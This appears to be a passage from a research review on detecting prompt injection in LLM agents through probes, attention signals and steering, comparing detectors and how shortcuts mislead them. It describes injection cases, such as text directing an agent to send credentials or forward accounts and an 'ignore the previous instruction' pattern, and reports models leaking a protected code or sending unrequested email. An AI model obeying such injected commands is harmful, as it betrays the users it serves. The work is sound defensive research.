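To test whether any of this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 injections against an agent built on gpt-oss-20b. The agent's task was to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same and wrote 212 templates for the text around it. Some templates stated that the command came from the user or from a tool, some imitated the message formats of other models, and some gave no role.

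The researchers measured the average Userness of the command's tokens before the agent responded. The success rate rose almost steadily from 2% in the group of attempts with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. An attack that the researchers designed to imitate a different trusted role also succeeded more often when the probe was more confident that the text belonged to that role.

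Userness might just be a roundabout way of identifying the templates that claim to be the user. These made up 24% of the templates but all of the top 5% by Userness. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that takes the declared role into account:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the attack succeeds and $U$ is the Userness, from 0 to 1. $D_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the template declares the command to be the user's and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the template declares it to be tool output and 0 otherwise. Among templates that declare the same role, higher Userness predicts a higher success rate. For a template that declares tool output, for example, raising $U$ from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the predicted success rate from about 10% to about 55%. These results come from one small model, but Gupta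 and Tembey tried an adapted version of the probes on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. It also separated successful attacks from harmless text (AUROCs of 0.822 and 0.802) better than it separated unsuccessful attacks from harmless text (0.631 and 0.757).

It's harder to show that the agent obeys *because* it takes the command to be the user's. The usual test would be to steer along the probe's direction and see whether obedience changes. charlescye, who posts as one of the paper's authors, discussed this online with someone who had tried it and agreed that the probe directions are only "downstream measurements" of the role feature. The team got some good steering results early on, but they weren't robust.

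The case for causation rests instead on the experiment's design, which charlescye compares to the instrumental variables that economists use when they cannot control a cause directly. The researchers can't set the perceived role directly, but they can shift it by changing the template. The command stays the same, and Userness is measured before the agent responds, so the response cannot have caused it. A third factor could still cause both, but it would have to vary with real role tags, respond to declared roles and influence compliance. charlescye thinks any such factor would be role itself or a part of it.

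This argument holds only if the template affects obedience solely through the perceived role. A template might also make the command stand out from the page, or make the page look as if it had ended. In the regression, a template that declares the user still has about 4.4 times the odds of success of one that declares a tool at the same Userness. Either the probe measures the perceived role imprecisely, or the declaration also works in another way. Role confusion is still a plausible and probably important cause, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the whole mechanism.

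### Reading the outcome of a conflict

A model could also correctly represent who gave each instruction and still follow the wrong one. Ye and colleagues tested their probes on 160 prompts in which the system and the user give conflicting instructions. The ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted with an AUROC of 0.74 whether the model would follow the user's instruction, compared with 0.59 for token count. The ratio is a useful predictor, but it leaves a lot about which instruction wins unexplained.

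In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions that a program can check, such as answering in JSON or in plain English, and put one in the system prompt and the other in the user message. They tested each pair in both arrangements on eight models. Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

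Models follow some instructions more readily than others, whoever gives them, so the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b followed an instruction 19 to 45 percentage points more often when it came from the system. The source made almost no difference for Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-E2B. Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models followed the system's instruction 15 to 29 points less often than in the baseline.

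Llama-3.1-8B was the most extreme of these, following the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts. Even so, a probe on its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything, predicted which side would win with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two outcomes, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only the pair of instructions, which side gave each one and how the prompt phrased them reached 0.80, so the activations contain much more information about the outcome than the type of prompt does.

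The probe predicts which instruction *will* win, which in this model is usually the user's. This does not show that the model represents the system's instruction as the one that *should* win. Balp-Straffon and colleagues are not surprised that the outcome can be read from the model, since a model that produces both outcomes has to encode the difference somewhere.

The results on two other models are less impressive than they first appear. The best balanced accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.951, but that probe was at the last token of the reply, so it wasn't predicting the outcome. The best on gpt-oss-20b was 0.930, at the first token of the reply. On both models, probes trained and tested at the end of the system prompt also did well, even though the model had not yet reached the user's conflicting instruction. At that point a probe can at most detect that a certain kind of system instruction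 tends to win or lose.

The probes also transferred badly. A probe trained at the end of the system prompt performed at chance elsewhere in the text. Probes trained on one category of conflict and tested on another had an average balanced accuracy of 0.50 on Qwen and 0.56 on gpt-oss. These probes didn't find a general signal for "the system is winning", if one exists. An auditor could not train a probe on formatting disputes and expect it to work on a stranger's emailed request for the quarterly accounts.

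### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Balp-Straffon and colleagues used three standard methods to find three directions that separate the two outcomes on Llama-3.1-8B. The average cosine similarity for each pair of directions was between 0.02 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. With so little overlap, they can hardly all be the direction the model relies on, and accuracy alone doesn't show which of them, if any, the model uses.

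So the researchers steered. They picked four conflicts, trained a separate probe on each at layer 12, and averaged the four directions into a single direction $\mathbf{v}$. While the model wrote its reply, they replaced the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at that layer with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

With $\alpha = 7$, compliance with the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.530. These figures exclude broken output. This matters because with another direction, 98.3% of the replies were repetitive loops, yet the checking program still reported a compliance rate of 0.276. At $\alpha = 5$, the averaged direction reached 0.395, while each of the four directions on its own reached between 0.11 and 0.26. The direction that separated the outcomes best reached only 0.156, and it caused refusals and repetition.

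An auditor who chose a direction by its accuracy would thus have picked one that barely changes behaviour. Unlike the probes, the steering provides evidence that changing the layer-12 activations can switch which instruction the model follows. But like any such edit, it doesn't show how the unsteered model settles conflicts. A better test would be to remove the direction, or swap its value between a run where the system instruction wins and one where the user instruction wins, and see whether the outcomes change accordingly.

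The new compliance was also sometimes odd. In one example, with $\alpha$ at 5, the model was asked how to save money, with a system instruction to answer in the present tense and a user instruction to answer in the past tense. The steered model answered in the future tense, saying that the user would not be able to find any practical way to do it. The checking program mainly looked for past-tense verbs, so it counted this as following the system instruction. Each of the four conflicts was run both ways round, and two of the eight resulting arrangements did not respond to the steering at all. The experiment covers only one model and only conflicts over formatting and wording, so it's weak evidence about how an agent decides whether to send a file.

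Probing and steering results sometimes agree. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports that probes could predict a model's final answer before it began to reason, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, and that steering along the same directions changed the answer more than half the time. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) offers some causal evidence about how models represent a message's source. It studied how 25 chat models internally distinguish their own messages from the user's and the system's. Copying the part of the activations that marks a model's own messages into a user message made models claim that message as their own, although twelve of the 25 models had no such marker.

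### Changing how much each instruction counts

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, intervened without looking for a direction at all. Their method works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. At the last token of the prompt, each head computes

$$\mathbf{o} = \sum_t a_t \mathbf{v}_t$$

where $a_t$ is the attention the head pays to token $t$ and the value vector $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the information it takes from there. Because this is a sum, the researchers can calculate how much the system's instruction and the user's instruction each contribute, through a given head, to the score of the first word the model is about to write. Wherever the user's instruction contributes more, they multiply the value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25.

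On a set of simple conflicts, this raised compliance with the system prompt from under 18% to between 70% and 92%, depending on the model and the wording. When a sentence was instead added to the system prompt saying that the model must always follow the instruction, compliance reached 32% at best. The gains were smaller on IHEval, a broader benchmark that includes conflicts with tool outputs, where Llama-3.1-8B went from 11.4% to 38.3% and Qwen2.5-32B from 42.8% to 63.8%.

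These effects are much larger than those Balp-Straffon and colleagues achieved, but they reveal less about what the model represents, because the researchers mark which text has priority. In another experiment, the same edit successfully made models favour an intern's instruction over a chief executive's. Editing every head raised compliance about as much as editing the selected ones (83.9% compared with 83.5% in one setting), though it produced repetitive text 14 times as often. If the selected heads were a special mechanism for ranking instructions, one might expect the choice of heads to matter more. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether these heads form a stable circuit for priority.

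The edit can also damage other abilities. A cruder version, which turns down the whole user message, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on the general knowledge test MMLU from 66.1 to 57.6. A milder setting lowered the score by only 1.9 points and still raised compliance from 6.8% to 60.6%.

### Right decision, wrong reply

The gap between having information and using it also shows up in models' written reasoning. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* calls its method white-box, but the method reads reasoning traces, not activations. In one test, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user's last message asked for the previous reply in French. The model obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when the researchers asked it whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked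 instruction, it was almost always right, however long the conversation. So the model could work out the conflict from the text, but it may not have done so while writing the French reply, since a direct question can prompt a computation that wouldn't otherwise happen.

The researchers then examined the reasoning behind failures on three models to see whether the model had overlooked an instruction, ranked the instructions wrongly, or decided correctly and then broke the rule anyway. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed with the two instructions next to each other, it had mostly ranked them wrongly. As the conversation grew longer, it increasingly overlooked the system's instruction. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in conflicts over protected information, it had usually reached the right decision but didn't carry it out.

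In one such failure, the system prompt contained a secret access code and said not to include it in the reply. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must stay out of the reply, then wrote pseudocode that included it. A probe that detected this decision during the reasoning might well have predicted that the system's instruction would win. Checking the finished draft catches this kind of error more directly. When models reviewed and corrected their own drafts, violations of formatting and wording rules fell by 81% to 99%, but many of Claude's leaks got through because it approved refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

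## Can internal signals show that an agent is following text it read during the task?

Most of the conflicts discussed so far were between a system prompt and a user's message, both in place before the model began to answer. The email assistant faces a conflict mid-run, when a tool returns a stranger's email. Several groups have looked for a change in a model's activations or attention at that moment. Each of their detectors scores well on some test, but the tests use different labels, and only some of those labels concern whether the model obeyed the text.

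### Comparing a model before and after it reads

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compared the model with itself. Their method, TaskTracker, takes one reading when the model has seen only the user's task and another when it has also seen the external text. Each time, a short prompt tells the model to complete the sentence "All requests that I am going to execute now are:", and the researchers record the activation at the last token, before the model writes anything. They then subtract:

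$$\Delta = \mathbf{h}(\text{task} + \text{external text}) - \mathbf{h}(\text{task})$$

A linear probe classifies the difference $\Delta$ as clean or poisoned. Ideally, the subtraction removes whatever is specific to the user's task, so that one probe works for any task.

The researchers built more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs and inserting a second task into some of the paragraphs. The training data used harmless tasks, such as trivia questions. The test data had malicious requests, coding tasks and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best layer's AUROC was between 0.994 and 0.999.

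One control tested whether the probe merely detects questions. The poisoned paragraphs told the model to answer a question, while the clean ones included the same question as ordinary prose, with phrasing like "you may be wondering". On a small Phi-3 model, the probe's AUROC was around 0.6 in the early layers but at least 0.989 in the later ones. The later layers therefore distinguish an instruction to answer a question from a mention of that question.

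Another experiment suggests that the reading depends partly on how the model treats the text. The researchers asked Mixtral to summarise chat logs, which contain many requests that the model should not carry out. They used a second version of the detector, which measures a distance between the two readings. The average distance was 1.15 when the prompt only described the text as a conversation. It fell to 0.54 when the prompt emphatically told the model to ignore any instructions in the text, close to the 0.55 average for ordinary clean documents.

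However, the distances were about the same whether or not the model went on to carry out the inserted task. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because detecting any drift is easier than predicting which attacks will succeed. But an auditor can't use TaskTracker to determine whether the email assistant is about to forward the accounts. The researchers also say it is unclear what the activations capture. They think it may be something structural rather than the meaning of the task, since even early layers often separate clean from poisoned text.

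Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped the comparison in *PIShield*. They give the model the external text without the user's task and train a linear probe on the activation at the last token. They report that PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks. In the same tests, TaskTracker wrongly flagged 86% and 71% of the clean texts in two sets of long documents. These tests somewhat favour PIShield, because its training data included passages of up to 10,000 words, while TaskTracker was trained on single paragraphs.

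PIShield relies on injections being instructions. It doesn't receive the user's request, so it cannot check whether an instruction in an email is part of the user's task. It might well flag the stranger's question about the delivery even if the employee had asked the assistant to answer it.

### Probes in a running agent

Dong and colleagues' probes draw on the whole run. They read the activation next to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and a step counts as exposed if the most recent tool result contains an attack. The researchers collected about 61,000 AgentDojo runs for most models, under 92 combinations of task suite, system prompt and attack wording. They trained the probes on eight combinations and tested them on 16 others, in which the suite, system prompt and attack were all new.

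Across eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the best layer's AUROC on the new combinations was between 0.934 and 0.979. Random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The best layer was the second of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and the 92nd of 93 in Kimi-K3, so an auditor would have to search for it separately in each model. Dong and colleagues chose the layer by its score on the test data, which somewhat inflates the AUROCs. Even a probe trained on a single combination reached 0.944 on GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters.

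The label depends only on the most recent tool result, so it can miss earlier injections in longer runs. Suppose the email assistant opens the injected email, checks a harmless calendar entry, and then forwards the accounts. The forwarding step counts as unexposed because the calendar entry is clean. When the researchers instead counted an injection anywhere in the earlier context, the AUROC on Qwen3-8B fell to between 0.874 and 0.932.

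The signal also fades within a step. On Qwen3-8B, the best AUROC was at least 0.973 at the positions around the assistant marker, 0.935 after the model finished reasoning, and 0.794 after it wrote its tool call. The pattern was similar on Qwen3.5-9B. The signal seems to reflect what the model has just read more than what it is about to do.

Probes can still detect an agent's exposure to injected text when the attack succeeds. In one test, another language model rewrote injected tool results until the agent complied, and the researchers kept 500 successful runs each for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. The existing probes detected exposure in these runs with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992, respectively. The rewriting targeted only the agent, so an attacker who optimised against the probe directly might be harder to detect.

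Dong and colleagues also tried to find out what the probes respond to. They wrote 128 candidate statements, placed each one as a multiple-choice question at the start of the model's reasoning, and checked how closely the model's answers matched the probe's scores and the true labels. "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the closest match for any model. For Qwen3-8B, the closest match was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." A model could agree with that statement and still follow the directive. In the three models that attacks fooled least often, the closest match was about injected text influencing the model's own plans. These results are correlations, and they depend on which statements the researchers included.

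### Knowing and acting

The gap between exposure and behaviour is clearest in the 634 flagged steps on Qwen3-8B mentioned earlier. GPT-5.4 sorted these steps after reading only Qwen3-8B's reasoning and action at each one. It judged that Qwen3-8B named the risk but took no defensive action in nearly half of the steps, and that it both identified the risk and acted safely in 22.1%.

A model can take no defensive action and still not obey the injection. Of the steps where the model defended itself, 92.9% came from runs where the attack failed, but they made up only 47.8% of all steps from such runs. These figures imply that about 140 of the 494 steps without a proper defence also came from runs where the attack failed. The steps came from two of the hardest combinations in the benchmark, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents behave like this in general.

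It is also debatable whether the model recognises a threat in these cases, since its activations may distinguish injected text from other text without such recognition. When the model writes that an email contains a suspicious instruction, its reasoning is separate evidence of recognition, but in steps where it never mentions the risk, the probe is the only evidence. Dong and colleagues found that exposure is about as easy to read from the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B (AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945), which the developer had not yet trained to act as assistants, as from the assistant versions.

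The researchers then used the probe to trigger a defence. When the probe's score passes 0.5, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short warning that the model has just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of attacks from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the same warning at every step cut it to 3.6%, so the probe did little to block more attacks. It made more difference on clean tasks, where the agent completed 69.1% when the probe triggered the warning and 54.3% when the warning was always present.

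Even an explicit warning sometimes failed. In one run, the user asked for a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sundays. The model's reasoning began with the inserted warning. The model then restated the request and correctly picked a restaurant, but went on to send an email the user hadn't asked for.

Obedience was harder to predict directly than exposure, and the attack-success probes on Qwen3-8B scored lower. This is probably partly because exposure is already settled when the probe is applied, while success depends on reasoning and tool calls that the model has yet to sample. The lower scores are therefore not strong evidence that the model lacks an internal signal for obedience.

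### Attention moving away from the task

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) looked at attention instead of activations. They found that when a prompt contains an injection, certain attention heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. They call this shift the distraction effect, and their detector measures it at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers.

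Only some heads behave this way, so the researchers first had to find them. They took 30 harmless sentences and made a second version of each by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction and say a random word. They kept a head if

$$\mu_{\text{clean}} - 4\sigma_{\text{clean}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the original instruction. On Llama-3-8B, about 0.3% of heads passed. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, give the score that the public code then computes from the selected heads $H$:

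$$\text{FS} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \frac{A_h(I)}{A_h(I) + A_h(D)}$$

$A_h(I)$ is the total attention from head $h$ to the instruction, and $A_h(D)$ is its total attention to the external data. If 0.3 of a head's attention goes to the employee's request and 0.1 goes to the emails, the head contributes 0.75. If the fourth email reverses those amounts, the head contributes 0.25. A low average counts as a sign of attack.

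On two sets of short prompts, Hung and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 across five small models. They also found that the styles of attack with higher success rates drew more attention away from the original instruction. This suggests that the score reflects how often a model obeys injected instructions as well as whether they are present, though only as an average over each style. The score also ignores the value vectors, so an email could have little effect on a head's output even if the head attends to it heavily.

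### Five methods, separated by outcome

Gupta and Tembey compared five detectors: PIShield, Attention Tracker, Dong and colleagues' exposure probe, a role probe and the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model may be about to use. They ran all five on the same 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless controls in the same template. Each prompt had a trusted task, such as summarising a document, followed by a clearly marked block of external content. GPT-5.6-luna judged that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B followed the injected instruction in 800 attacks and Gemma-4-26B-A4B in 569. None of the detectors was trained on these outcomes.

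The table gives each method's AUROC for telling successful attacks from the controls, and then for telling failed attacks from the same controls.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
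| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker and PIShield score almost the same over all attacks on Qwen (0.794 and 0.793), but Attention Tracker is much better on the attacks that worked and PIShield is much better on those that didn't. This difference would be easy to miss without scoring the two groups separately.

Gupta and Tembey explain PIShield's results by arguing that a blatant injection, such as one telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, produces a strong signal but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one produces a weaker signal and is more likely to work. The same reasoning applies to the Jacobian lens, which looks for words like "injection" and "fraud". On Gemma, the lens performed close to chance on successful attacks, which would make sense if the model mostly obeyed instructions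 it had not identified as attacks.

In terms of the auditor's three questions, PIShield mainly provides evidence that an instruction is present, and the Jacobian lens mainly provides evidence that the model has recognised it as suspicious. Attention Tracker comes closest to showing whether the model is acting on the instruction, because to follow an injected instruction the model has to use attention to bring information from the external text to the point where it starts its answer. The role probe instead measures how much the text resembles a system message to the model, which may help explain why the model obeys.

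The exposure probe doesn't fit this scheme neatly. Dong and colleagues trained it to detect presence, but it did better on successful attacks, especially on Gemma. A probe's training label doesn't determine what the probe will respond to in a new setting.

These figures compare successful and failed attacks separately with harmless text, so they don't measure how well a detector separates the two kinds of attack. Attention Tracker's average score on Qwen, where higher means more suspicious, was 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for failed ones. The difference is clear, but the detector would still flag some attacks that the model resisted.

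The successful attacks may also differ from the failed ones in ways unrelated to obedience. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that had worked. The strengthened versions end with an added line that presents the injected instruction as authoritative, and this line could itself attract the model's attention. They make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so they may account for part of Attention Tracker's advantage there. But on Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, and the advantage is just as large.

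The comparison also tested the models in conditions unlike those of a working agent, since they wrote a single response with their reasoning turned off and called no tools. The exposure probe was trained on AgentDojo runs, which look quite different from these prompts. PIShield normally reads only the external text, but here it also received the trusted task, so even the harmless prompts contained an instruction. The Jacobian lens read some tokens of the response, which gave it information that the other methods lacked. Gupta and Tembey work for Operant AI, a security company, and describe their results as an early indicator. The results are more useful for understanding what these adapted signals measure than for choosing a product.

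### Does the attention signal survive in agents?

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, at the step where the agent reads the injected tool result. Its AUROC averaged 0.57 across five small models, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.97 on a set of short prompts. On two other sets of attacks on agents, it reached 0.72 and 0.89. The AgentDojo test had only 51 samples because longer runs did not fit in memory. HiddenLayer, another security company, sponsored the work.

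This result need not contradict Gupta and Tembey's. Kawasaki and Lee measured whether an injection was present, without separating successful attacks from failed ones, and Attention Tracker's scores for failed attacks were also low in the five-method comparison. But the method also seems to work poorly on agents' long tool results. Kawasaki and Lee found that the scores of clean and injected inputs largely overlapped there, although Hung and colleagues had concluded that the length of the data hardly affects the score. Zou and colleagues similarly found that Attention Tracker wrongly flagged at least 98% of clean long documents.

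The choice of heads seems to be part of the cause. Attention Tracker keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls during an attack. On AgentDojo, Kawasaki and Lee found that 41.7% of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B attended relatively more to the user's task when an injection was present. Their version uses every head and learns a weight for each. When trained on AgentDojo examples, it reached an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.62 for Attention Tracker with the same training data. Attention therefore does carry information about injections in agents, but heads chosen on short artificial prompts may be the wrong ones to watch. The new version also needs training examples from the right setting, since it scored at most 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on any of the other three collections.

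### Training on obedience itself

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that an injection's presence and the model's obedience to it need separate detectors. It computes, for every head, the same kind of attention ratio as Attention Tracker, then trains two linear probes on the full list of ratios. One probe predicts whether the data contains an injection, and the other predicts whether the model will follow it. The system refuses an input only if both probes flag it.

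This would help when the email assistant is going to ignore the line about the accounts anyway, because blocking the fourth email then deprives the employee of a summary without preventing any harm. Qin and colleagues therefore report how often a defence rejects inputs whose injection the model would have resisted, separately from false alarms on clean inputs.

According to Gupta and Tembey, the presence probe in BASIS separated injected from clean inputs with an AUROC of 1.000 across six models. The same probe's score predicted which injections the model would follow with an AUROC of only 0.707, while the probe trained on obedience reached 0.953. Both probes use the same attention ratios at the same token, so the difference comes from their training labels.

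The score of 0.953 is well above what Dong and colleagues achieved when predicting whether attacks would succeed, but the task was probably easier because BASIS predicts a single response, while an agent may take several more steps before an attack succeeds or fails. The obedience probe also needs labelled cases of the specific model following injected instructions, which are harder to collect if the model rarely does so.

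The advantage of reading a model's internals is clearest before the agent acts. Afterwards, the log may be enough. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) almost perfectly separated injections that agents obeyed from those they resisted, using only synthetic records of the agents' steps.

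## Do the detectors respond to the injected instruction or to its surroundings?

A probe trained to detect injections may instead be detecting the length of the text or the position of the injection. If the injected email came fourth in every test inbox, a probe could do very well by counting the emails read so far, without detecting any instruction. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Testing the probe on new data, the usual safeguard, doesn't reveal the problem if the new data come from the same benchmark and contain the same shortcut.

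Dong and colleagues' exposure probes score highly, but they may be responding to the injection's surroundings. The negative cases come from the same attacked runs as the positive ones, either before the injection arrived or after the agent had moved on. The two groups therefore differ in their position in the run and in how much text the agent has just read, as well as in the injection.

### Passing the test without the model

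Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested how well such differences alone could reveal an injection in one computer-use agent, which operates websites by reading screenshots and text. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and added an injection at one step of each, either as a banner on the screenshot or as text in a description of the page's structure or in a tool result. Their baseline uses only the step number, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt is than in the clean version of the same step, and nothing from the model itself.

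On both kinds of text injection, this baseline separated the classes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, while a linear probe on the model's activations reached only 0.705 and 0.771. The perfect score is partly a result of the test's design, because the extra length is zero at every clean step and positive at every injected one. A monitor in real use has no clean version to compare with. The probe's lower scores suggest that it didn't make full use of length. The baseline therefore shows that a detector could pass this test without detecting an instruction, but it doesn't show what the probe had learned.

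A comparison with harmless text gives stronger evidence against the probes. When Li and colleagues inserted harmless text of about the same length at the same step, the probes scored it higher than the malicious text in 70% of runs for page descriptions and 85% for tool results.

The banners add almost no tokens, so the length baseline fell to 0.614, while the probe reached 0.998. The researchers then redrew each banner in the same place, font and colour with different content. The probe also scored 0.998 at separating gibberish of the same character count from clean steps, and it could not tell the gibberish from the real injection (0.489). A coloured rectangle without text scored only 0.691, so the probe was responding to more than the presence of a box.

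The probe did somewhat better at distinguishing the injections from harmless interface instructions, with an AUROC of 0.718, and it scored the injection higher in 18 of 20 pairs. It may therefore respond partly to meaning, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The test used only 20 runs and five different harmless instructions. The gibberish also kept the attacks' punctuation and capitals, so the probe may have learned the typical punctuation and capitalization of attacks.

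### The same conversation without the injection

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a larger test on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs per model and trained probes with Dong and colleagues' method. Their baseline uses seven statistics that a real monitor could compute. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the number of tool outputs so far, and the other three are lengths.

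These seven numbers gave AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on new tasks in applications from the training data, and 0.91 to 0.96 in new applications. The standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. Position alone gave 0.80 to 0.86.

To test whether the probes relied on such cues, Kale and Vishwanath made several versions of the same scenario. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file containing it. In the real attack, the file also contains a formatted block, addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name, that orders a payment to the attacker. The "clean twin" has only the bill. The "look-alike" keeps the block and the signature but replaces the payment order with a note that a planning meeting has moved to Friday. A fourth version presents the payment order as plain text, and a fifth replaces it with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as to bring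 a laptop to a workshop. A good probe would flag only the two versions with the payment order.

At the default threshold of 0.5, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, 98% of the look-alikes and 90% of the harmless instructions in familiar applications. But they usually scored the real attack above its twin, with a median AUROC of 0.87. The moment in the conversation probably already pushes the score past 0.5, and the injection pushes it higher. The probes respond to both the injected instruction and its surroundings, and the standard test cannot separate the two effects.

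### Training on matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath's remedy is to add matched negatives, harmless training examples that share everything with an attack except the malicious request. For each formatted attack, they added its clean version and a harmless look-alike. They also added the other steps of clean runs as negatives and plain-text attacks as positives, so that neither position nor formatting would predict the label. Because they also switched to a more strongly regularised classifier, they trained it on the standard data as well, to separate the effect of the new classifier from that of the new data.

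The table gives medians over the six models. The last column counts only attacks that the agent carried out and uses a stricter threshold, which flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

| Probe | Applications | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Familiar | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 79% |
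| New classifier, standard data | Familiar | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% | 91% |
| New classifier, matched negatives | Familiar | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% | 95% |
| Standard | New | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% | 80% |
| New classifier, standard data | New | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% | 69% |
| New classifier, matched negatives | New | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% | 82% |

In familiar applications, the new data accounts for most of the drop in false alarms, while the new classifier accounts for most of the increase in successful attacks caught. Training on twins corrects a different shortcut from training on look-alikes. Adding only twins to the training data cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut false alarms on twins only to 45%, so it matters that twins are matched by position.

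In new applications, the probe raises few false alarms but misses many plain-text attacks at the default threshold. Detection also varies a lot by model. With each threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, matched negatives raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B and from 78% to 96% on Qwen3-8B. They made no difference on gpt-oss-20b and slightly reduced detection on two Nemotron models. On Qwen3.5-9B, both probes performed poorly, catching 23% and 31% of attacks.

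The remedy also matters less if the operator chooses the threshold carefully. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of the new application's normal tool outputs, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the probe with matched negatives caught 74%. A threshold that strict is already above the scores of most clean twins. The shortcut makes test scores misleading, but a well-tuned monitor can still be useful.

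A monitor may not need activations at all. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple text classifier on the words of the latest tool output, using the same matched data. In familiar applications, it caught a median of 100% of successful attacks at the stricter threshold, compared with 95% for the probe. In new applications, it caught 38% with the threshold carried over from training, while the probe caught 82%. With a threshold set on the new application's traffic, the text classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%. The probe's advantages were that its threshold carried over better and that it was better at catching plain-text attacks. AgentDojo reuses the same attacker accounts, which may have helped both detectors in familiar applications.

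An auditor could run the same comparisons on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature labelled "instruction inside a document", but these experiments tested only linear probes. SAE features have their own stability problems.

### Detecting wrong actions under attack

A change in surroundings can also weaken a probe that isn't trained to detect injections. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes to predict whether an agent's next tool call would differ from the benchmark's reference answer. The email assistant can make this kind of error, such as choosing the wrong tool, even when its inbox contains no injection.

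The probes were trained only on ordinary AgentDojo runs, then tested on ordinary runs and on runs under three kinds of attack. The baselines were simple measures of the model's uncertainty, such as entropy averaged over the tool call. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC was 0.695 on ordinary runs, 0.702 under prompt injection and 0.731 under tool poisoning. It fell to 0.431 under the system override attack, so the probe ranked correct calls as riskier than wrong ones slightly more often than the reverse. Entropy reached 0.758 in the same condition. Only six of 72 comparisons across three models showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. All six came from Qwen2.5-14B under system override and favoured the uncertainty measures.

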